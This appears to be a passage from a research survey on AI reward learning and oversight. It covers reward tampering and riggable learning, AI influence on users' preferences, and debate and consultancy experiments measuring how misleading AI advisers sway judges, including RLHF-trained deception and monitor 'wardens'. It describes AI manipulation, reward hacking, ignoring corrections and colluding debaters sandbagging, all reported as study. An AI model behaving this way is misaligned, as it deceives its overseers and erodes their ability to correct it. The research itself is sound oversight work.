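- "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago." The AI can't change what someone has already written, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour." The AI can write the message itself, so the process is highly riggable.
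- "Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on." The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. The process is uninfluenceable again.

The last of these generalises to any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, such as staying switched off. For each possible world, they ask which histories that policy would produce, and which reward functions the original process would learn from them:

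P(*R* | world) = Σ over histories of P(history | default policy, world) × P(*R* | history)

The left-hand side is a fixed link between worlds and reward functions, as the definition of uninfluenceable learning requires. The agent's real actions do not appear in it. The counterfactual oracle in the previous section works the same way, but its counterfactual is "nobody reads the answer" instead of "nobody turned you on".

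In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the construction also works in a simulated version of the career problem. An agent moves around a grid of twelve squares, starting with the father one square to its west, the mother two squares to its east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. It asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and it loses 0.1 points per move. The money is worth 10 points if banker is the right career, and the stethoscope is worth 1 point if doctor is. Until it asks a parent, the agent considers each career 50% likely to be right.

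Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is whatever she would say. They scored both agents against that standard:

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
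|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother and back, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent is already certain that the mother will say "banker", it makes a pointless trip to hear her say it, because only a real answer can change its reward function. When it is certain that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids asking. Until it asks, it values the money at 5 points, half of 10, and expects 4.9 after the 0.1-point penalty for one move. Its true score is −0.1, since the money is worth nothing to a doctor. An AI that avoided consulting a panel whenever it expected a rejection would be making the same mistake.

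The scores also depend on the default policy, which the designers chose before the agent did anything. The mother's answer counts as correct only because that policy leads to her. If it led to the father, the correct career in the table's first row would be doctor, and the agent that takes the money would have got it wrong. So the construction stops the agent from choosing whom to believe, but the designers must make that choice instead.

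The guarantee also covers only the AI's goal, not the people around it. Suppose the goal in the envelope would have been to reduce deaths from heart attacks, and the AI concludes that this means closing the small hospital. It gains nothing by trying to change its goal. But if officials have to approve the closure, it may gain by persuading them, and their endorsement would still be weak evidence. Their endorsement is less necessary when the AI can't influence its goal, because people no longer rely on that endorsement to decide what the AI should pursue.

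### Rewards from a world that did not happen

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to agents whose users update the reward function over time. In its example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary agent that maximises its recorded reward uses the switches to set both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

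Their counterfactual agent compares two copies of events. In one, the robot acts as it really does. In the other, it follows a safe policy, which here means going to the user and staying there. At each step it gets

reward = *R*(actual state; reward function that the safe policy would have led to)

The robot predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing from the switches, because they change only the actual world's reward function.

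Everitt and colleagues prove that the only reason such an agent can have to influence its real reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. They assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, carries no information about how the world works, and scores only the state of the world, not the reward function itself. These assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. For instance, if other people can see an AI's goal and react to it, the AI may have reason to change its goal so that they will cooperate.

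Even when the assumptions hold, the agent still gains by learning what people would have said, so it may press them for the answer. Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example. The guarantee rules out manipulating the answer, but it does not rule out harsh ways of obtaining it.

The agent may also ignore a correction that people actually make if they would not have made it in the counterfactual world. Suppose an AI closes the small hospital, and a year later officials learn that ambulances keep getting stuck at a level crossing. They tell the AI to give more weight to journey times. If the safe policy was to leave everything alone, the hospital would still be open in the counterfactual world and nobody would have noticed the crossing. The new instruction comes from experience, not manipulation, but the AI has no reason to follow it.

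Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs to deal with this. The agent would pursue the counterfactual goal but plan as if nobody would ever replace its learning process, so it would have no reason to resist if someone did. Users could then switch it to following their current instructions. This looks like a sensible precaution, but the switch works equally well for users whom the AI has persuaded that its goal needs changing.

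### When the people themselves change

The envelope protects a judgment by tying it to a particular moment or imagined world, so it matters whether people's judgments at that moment deserve such authority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Her earlier request is the kind of prior judgment people make to protect themselves, but she may have had good reasons to change her mind.

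The usual mathematical model of an agent, the Markov decision process, has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) extends this model to cases where the AI can influence how a person evaluates events. It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

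In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing he goes back to his natural state. His evaluations are as follows:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but in his influenced state he wants the AI always to show it. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

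Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made in the state he is in at the time. Doing nothing for *H* steps scores 10*H* points. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

| Number of steps | Do nothing every time | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
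| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the AI does best by turning Bob into someone who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term clicks pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for cases where one action permanently changes how a person evaluates outcomes. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make it, because her initial objection counts only once, however strong it is.

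A defender of this objective could reply that the scores are wrong. If Bob's natural self dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob's influenced self could raise his own scores in response, and neither self would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same thing to both selves, which philosophers and economists dispute.

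Making the AI short-sighted does not solve the problem either. It works in Bob's case, where an AI that looks only one step ahead leaves him alone. But in another of their examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait that she likes at first but that later leaves her disillusioned. A system that plans ahead avoids the clickbait because it accounts for this later loss, but a short-sighted one chooses it. Limiting an AI's horizon while people still see its output is a much weaker protection than the counterfactual oracle's, which also hid the answer.

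### Lock-in

An AI could also evaluate everything by the preferences Bob had at the beginning. If Bob starts in his natural state, this works well, because the AI never shows him a conspiracy theory.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, however, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he comes to his senses by chance and tells the AI to stop, it will show him more, because his initial preferences favor this. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term that writers on the long-term future use for societies whose values become fixed. Asking Bob again at intervals might not help, because as long as the AI keeps him influenced, he will say he wants to stay that way.

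This could happen with a therapy chatbot without anyone intending harm. Suppose developers model what Charlie approves of while he endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to maximise the approval that the model predicts. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A veto held by Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would similarly have blocked change among their descendants, but the chatbot actively works to prevent change.

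Using initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him, although he then evaluates every step at −10. The AI has influenced him away from the preferences it serves. If his later dislike is made stronger, the result can be arbitrarily bad from his later point of view.

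### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which version of a person evaluates the AI's actions, and work out the best policy under each in several examples. The table shows the results for Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, and for the poet.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to the poet |
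|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Encourages poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing | Encourages poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been at each moment without the AI | Nothing | Encourages poetry |
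| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Nothing | Encourages poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each with a veto | Nothing | Nothing |

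Final reward is the closest of these to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. It gives an AI the most freedom to influence people because it doesn't take into account what they thought beforehand. It models an exposed judge, whose approval counts even if the AI's influence produced it.

Privileged reward includes Yudkowsky's proposal, because it lets designers evaluate everything by what an idealised version of a person would want. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to the result if the designers choose that version well, but the formal model doesn't specify which version to choose. Even with a good choice, the AI may influence the real person away from the preferences it is serving, as happened to the poet.

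ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and a policy qualifies if no version of the person that the AI could bring about would rather the AI did nothing:

expected score of the policy by *R*θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by *R*θ, for every θ

The AI then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. It may therefore influence the person if every version approves. This rules out showing Bob even one conspiracy theory, because his natural self would score that lower than doing nothing.

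Carroll and colleagues use an example about exercise to show that the two rows in which the AI does nothing for both men, though they look safest, can rule out influence that many people would approve of. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants nudges even on days when she will be tired. These are the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward therefore both prohibit the nudge.

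ParetoUD permits influence in only one example. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of him prefers this to the AI doing nothing. The result is still hardly reassuring, because Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as hard to assess, and a doctor who frightened a patient this way would have to justify it.

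Bob and Diana are the most important examples for this kind of evidence more broadly. Ratings alone can't show whether an AI informed people or manipulated them (Section 1). In the DR-MDP, this difficulty remains even if researchers know every version of a person's preferences exactly and how each of the AI's actions would change them. The trainer and the recommender differ in whether the change was legitimate, and somebody has to judge that on other grounds.

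### The person who never met the AI

The natural shifts and constrained objectives both depend on how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define this as the paths her preferences could take, and the probability of each, if the AI did nothing throughout. An AI influences her if its policy changes those probabilities. Unlike an envelope that holds only her initial preferences, this definition allows her to change her mind. But it counts a change as influence if it would not have occurred without the AI.

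Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed the same idea for systems that choose which items to show people online. They consider a user's initial preferences a crude baseline because people's tastes change anyway. They prefer to use as a baseline how the user's preferences would shift if a recommender chose items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

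Nobody can observe this baseline for a person who has used the real system, because she can't live through the same year twice. It also has to be available before anyone deploys a new system, or the harm may be done by the time anyone measures it. So Carroll, Dragan and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. From a user's history, the model estimates what she will prefer next, and they assume that they know how preferences turn into choices.
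2. They simulate the user's future under a proposed recommender. The model predicts her next choice, adds it to her history, and repeats the process.
3. They run the same simulation with the random recommender and compare the results.

Their measure of the difference considers the items that the user chooses under the proposed system. It takes the value of each item to her, given the preferences she has then, and subtracts its value to her given the preferences she would have had under the baseline:

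distance = Σ over time of expected [value of chosen item by induced preferences − value of the same item by baseline preferences]

Suppose a recommender has drawn someone into celebrity gossip. She now values a typical gossip item at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 with her baseline preferences, so each such item adds 0.7 to the distance. If she would have come to like gossip anyway, the distance stays near zero however many items she reads.

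In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. By the researchers' measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. The learned model predicted the changes almost as well as a calculation using the simulation's true rules.

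That accuracy is encouraging, but the simulated users changed their preferences according to a model from earlier research, and nobody knows how closely real people follow it. The training records also come from people who have already used some recommender. The method can estimate how their preferences would change from now on under a random recommender, but not what they would have been without any recommender. If an earlier system gave them a taste for gossip, the estimate starts from that taste. An unexposed panel replaces the model with real people, but it has the same problem if they have already absorbed the AI's influence from others.

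The baseline also treats good and bad influence alike. Carroll and colleagues say that it will flag some harmless systems, because no list of safe changes is complete. A tutor or therapist is useful because people end up different from how they would have been. A person may also turn out worse without the AI's influence. If someone's friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory, his baseline is to end up believing it, and an AI that talked him out of it would count as influencing him.

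### What the envelope already has to contain

All these models rely on a settled judgment that covers the question, which real people mostly lack. In the career example, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each parent always gives a definite answer that completely resolves the matter. A reward function scores every possible course of events, so an envelope that fixed an AI's goal would have to rank outcomes its writers had never imagined.

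Suppose officials had written, before any AI was involved, that the health service should save as many lives as it can without abandoning the countryside. The AI now calculates that closing the small hospital would save 12 lives a year and lengthen ambulance journeys by 15 minutes for 9,000 people. The instruction doesn't settle whether this counts as abandoning the countryside. If the AI interprets the instruction, its reading decides the case. If the AI instead predicts what the officials would have said about these figures, somebody has to choose which figures they would have seen, which brings back the problem of who prepares the context.

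Designers can improve the envelope, because the default policy in the construction can be almost anything. They could choose one under which the AI stays silent while officials spend a year consulting independent doctors, transport planners and villagers, and set the AI's goal to whatever the officials would conclude. That judgment is much better than a note written in ignorance, and the AI still can't influence it. But it contains only what people can work out without the AI, so it is least useful for plans that people can't understand without help. A very capable AI would be most valuable for those plans, and its persuasion is also most dangerous there.

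People can check instructions that someone wrote an hour ago, but they can only predict what someone would have written if the AI had never been turned on. Counterfactual oversight keeps its predictions of people's judgments accurate by sending a few cases to people, but nobody can turn an AI on and also observe what would have happened without it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to estimate this only if people's instructions result from causes that work the same way in both worlds. That is a fair assumption over an hour, but if an AI has helped to run a health service for ten years, the world without it would have had different elections, hospitals and public arguments. The imagined world also leaves out only one AI, so the predicted instructions would still reflect the influence of all the others.

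The words in the instruction need definitions too. Armstrong and colleagues note that for an agent that learns by "asking a parent", someone has to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. An AI might satisfy a careless definition by putting a leading question to an exhausted official. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle such details rigorously in advance. This conflicts with the usual advice to release complex systems cautiously and correct mistakes as they appear. The models offer no way to let people change the AI's goal when they are better informed but not when the AI has merely persuaded them.

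Part of the reason is that cognitive states mix beliefs with values. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that existing methods of learning reward functions from people also pick up moods, biases and factual mistakes. They think a change in someone's beliefs shouldn't generally count as a change in their reward function, but they expect the two to be very hard to separate in practice. If an official opposes the closure until she learns how many lives it would save, these methods record the same change as if a clever speech had altered what she cares about. A baseline without the AI would then penalise the AI for telling her the truth.

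These assumptions come closest to holding for narrow judgments that people have already made and expect to keep. Officials could write a rule today that no AI may alter patients' records to support its own recommendations. They need no help from an AI to understand that rule, and it covers most of the cases they care about. If they wanted to lift it after a long conversation with the AI, that would be a reason to look into the conversation. The assumptions fit less well when the question is whether 12 lives are worth the longer journeys. Most people have never considered that question, and they might well be right to change their minds because of the AI's figures.

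## Experiments on judges with and without the AI's arguments

An AI cannot persuade a judge who never hears from it, but she cannot learn from it either. Several teams have measured this loss by testing judges on questions with known answers, as Section 1 described. Most of these experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers mainly wanted to get correct answers from AIs they did not trust, but many also tested unaided judges, so their results show when a judge does better without hearing from the AI.

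### A story the judge cannot read

The experimenter first needs an adviser who knows something the judge does not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created this gap by letting the advisers read a text and hiding it from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same arrangement with language models as advisers. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, and had to pick the right one in one of three conditions:

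- An unaided judge saw only the question and the two answers.
- In consultancy, one AI that had read the story argued for one of the answers. The experimenters gave it the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge did not know which.
- In debate, two copies of the AI argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and each could reply to what the other had written in earlier rounds.

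The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which ones were real. To make the advisers persuasive, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, write 16 versions of each argument and used a second copy of the model to pick the most convincing. They limited each debate and each consultancy to 900 words.

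| Condition | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Twenty-one people made the 953 human judgments in consultancy and debate. People who heard one adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 18 percentage points more often than people who judged unaided. Differences in difficulty may account for part of this gap, because the unaided figure of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

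Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong human judgment. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that contradicted it. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. In debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence, and judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

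As Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. Accuracy fell when they made consultants more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had reported the same pattern when they compared skilled human debaters with weaker AI ones.

Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges who saw only the quotations, without the arguments around them. These judges were much more accurate than judges who saw both, because the arguments mainly helped the adviser with the wrong answer. This suggests a middle course between insulating judges and showing them the full argument, in which an AI may supply evidence that the judge can verify but no commentary. The AI would still choose the evidence, which is how the misleading consultants succeeded, so the judge would also need someone else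 who could add evidence.

### When the judge already has the information

Hiding a text from the judge creates an artificial kind of ignorance, because a very capable AI might have the same documents as the judge and simply reason about them better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers both situations with nine sets of questions. Three sets had an article hidden from the judge. The other six, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and questions about images, gave the judge everything the advisers had. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the advisers.

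Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy overall, but its results were mixed compared with unaided judges. Debate helped every judge except the weakest model when the questions relied on an article hidden from the judge, and brought little or no benefit otherwise. On the text questions without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, the weakest judge did better alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debating model, was less accurate after reading the arguments. Judges who were allowed to read the hidden article beat every other group, including those who had heard a debate about it.

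These judges therefore seem to have gained mostly information from an AI. In the hospital example, officials who could read the ambulance logs and death rates themselves might lose little by ignoring the AI's case for closing the hospital, but they would lose more if only the AI had the logs.

Reasoning is harder to pass on to a judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not use the point. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be poor stand-ins for human judges, since developers mostly train them to answer questions, not to judge arguments.

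### Judges who already hold an opinion

Most people who judge an AI's plan will start with an opinion, whereas few people have views about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 34 people who shared the mainstream scientific view and 34 sceptics. Each judge marked a claim true or false, spent three rounds questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two debaters arguing opposite sides, and then answered again.

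Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Consultancy barely changed it over another 448, from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small change combines two large effects. Judges were right about 84% of the time when their consultant argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. When a misleading consultant attacked a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it in only 49.3% of sessions.

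Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. They kept a correct answer against a misleading consultant in 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Those who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident after a consultancy, about twice the rise after a debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a much stronger persuader, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 human judges, split across five conditions, answered questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life". About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a consultant showed no significant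 change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate did improve the judges' accuracy, but the gain is less impressive than Khan's figures because the judges began below chance (50%) and finished only a little above it. The debaters in this study had no hidden text to quote from. Having small groups of judges vote, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further gain.

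The effect of a debate on AI judges without an implanted belief depended on the model. Compared with judging without arguments from either side, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4b did clearly worse, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who plan to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that arguments will help the AI judges.

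### When a judge does better to hear nothing

These studies give enough figures to work out when shielding a judge raises her accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability *p0* when unaided, *p1* when she hears honest help and *p2* when she hears misleading help, and that the help misleads with probability *q*. If she listens, her chance of being right is

(1 − *q*) × *p1* + *q* × *p2*

Shielding wins when *p0* is larger than this. As long as honest help leaves her more accurate than misleading help does, that happens when

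*q* > (*p1* − *p0*) ÷ (*p1* − *p2*)

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 90% with honest help and 40% with misleading help. Honest help raises her accuracy by 30 points and misleading help lowers it by 20, so she should listen unless more than 60% of the help is misleading. If 50% of it is misleading, listening makes her right 65% of the time. If 70% is misleading, listening makes her right 55% of the time, which is worse than answering alone.

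If *p2* is at least as high as *p0*, shielding the judge never makes her more accurate, because the top of the fraction is then at least as large as the bottom and *q* would have to exceed 100%. This can happen when misleading help contains facts she can check. A consultant who argues for the wrong ending of a story still has to quote from the story, and the quotations may give the judge more information than she had before. Conversely, if even honest help fails to raise her accuracy, she has no reason to listen.

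Rahman and colleagues published enough detail to apply the rule to real judges. The first three rows below pool their sessions by whether the consultant was arguing for the truth. The unaided figure comes from the judges' own first answers, and giving a first answer may affect a judge's later ones.

| Judges | Unaided | Honest help | Misleading help | Shielding wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
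| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 61% | 84% | 37% | 48% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 63% | 86% | 29% | 39% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 59% | 82% | 47% | 64% |
| Quiz takers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% (assumed) | 89% | 54% | 54% |

The last row uses figures from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it pushed towards the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it pushed towards the wrong one. Each question had two options, so they answered correctly in the other 54.3% of the cases where Claude pushed towards the wrong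 answer. The 70% accuracy for people working alone is an assumption, and if it were 60%, the threshold would rise to 83%.

Khan and colleagues give separate accuracy figures for honest and misleading consultants only in a chart, but their averages are enough to calculate a lower limit for the threshold. Their consultants misled half the time, so *p1* and *p2* average 78%. Even if judges were always right when the consultant was honest, *p2* would be 56% and the threshold about 91%. Any lower value of *p1* would make the threshold higher. For a judge who can't read the story but can trust the quotations, hearing a consultant is nearly always better than hearing nobody.

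A consultancy experiment directly tests the rule at *q* = 50%. The threshold lies above 50% if consultancy beats the unaided baseline and below 50% if it does worse. For Carro and colleagues' judges, it lies slightly below 50%, though the difference between consultancy and the baseline was well within chance.

The rule applies differently to debate, because the judge always hears both sides. Debate is better than shielding whenever its accuracy exceeds *p0*, as it did for human judges in all three studies. That result depends on someone arguing hard for the truth. If two copies of an AI both wanted officials to close the hospital for their own reasons, the copy assigned to oppose the closure might lose on purpose, and the debate would still look fair to the judge. None of these experiments gave the debaters a shared aim like that.

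### How often the help misleads

For ordinary questions, *q* is probably well below these thresholds. When Kenton and colleagues let consultants choose which answer to argue for, the consultants chose the wrong one on 12% of the questions with a hidden article, 16% of the other text questions and 29% of the questions with images. At those rates, even the mainstream judges of Rahman and colleagues would do better to hear the AI's arguments.

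Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by a consultant who had chosen the right answer and one who had chosen the wrong answer. A judge who believes whatever the adviser says has *p1* = 100% and *p2* = 0%, so the threshold becomes 100% − *p0*, or 40% for a judge who is right 60% of the time alone. Deferring to a mostly accurate AI can therefore look like good judgment in an experiment, even though it provides no oversight.

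In one of the first experiments in the field, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported that people chatting with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On general-knowledge questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who reached the wrong one, and those who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises the score when people and the model know different things, but it would not catch a model that was lying about something the person did not know.

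In their own preliminary test with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, but people who talked to it before answering were right only 69% of the time. Showing people short arguments for both answers brought them to 73%. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and then did their own research online. Half of them also received guidance from the model on what to look up, which made no difference overall. After the research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. If that pattern is general, a judge can't reliably undo exposure by looking things up afterwards.

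Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but mistakes are rarely equally bad when the question is how much power to give an AI. Suppose that an error caused by misleading help does 10 times as much damage as one that honest help would have prevented. The judge in the worked example still gains 30 points from honest help, but the 20-point loss from misleading help now counts as 200. Shielding is then better once *q* exceeds 30 ÷ 230, or about 13%, rather than 60%. With the same weighting, the threshold for the judges of Rahman and colleagues falls from 48% to about 9%.

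### Training that makes misleading help more convincing

The figures above come from models that nobody had trained specifically to persuade these judges. However, developers do train models on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and this can change *p2*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this training affects people who check models' answers to questions and the programs they write. The trained models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, so the evaluators became worse at spotting errors.

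As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Its answers became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves unsure. Evaluators therefore approved wrong answers that were argued well and withheld approval from right answers that were argued poorly.

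Training of this kind lowers *p2*, which makes shielding worthwhile sooner. If it cut the judge's accuracy under misleading help from 40% to 20% in the worked example, the rule's threshold for shielding would fall from 60% to 43%. A shift in the same direction appeared without any training in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where choosing the best of several drafts made consultants with the wrong answer more persuasive relative to those with the right one.

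Later evidence is mixed on whether training by debate avoids the problem. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another team that year, also led by Kenton, found that debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Both studies used AI judges, and a method that works with a weak model may fail with people, or vice versa.

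Work on weaker judges suggests that the size of the skill gap between judge and AI is a separate difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies judges whose verdicts serve as rewards for a stronger model, cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the advisers cooperate instead of compete. They reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify, which raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. This method would suit the question of how many lives the closure saves better than the question of whether saving them is worth the longer journeys.

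Reducing an argument to checks helps only if people carry out the checks properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrongly, and whoever uses the method has to supply both rates. With rates of 10% and 5%, at most about 15% of false claims would get through a single check. Designers could use such an estimate to assess how much misleading help could hurt a particular judge before they exposed her to it.

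### A second AI that warns the judge

Another approach lets the judge hear the AI but gives her a helper. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions while talking to an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. Each person met two helpful advisers and two with a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. Half the participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation, but could not block the adviser's messages.

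The manipulative advisers succeeded in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was a less capable model than the adviser (Gemini 2.5 Flash versus Gemini 3 Flash), which is encouraging for supervising strong systems with weaker ones. It helped least in hiring, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with AI models in place of people, in which wardens cut capable manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%.

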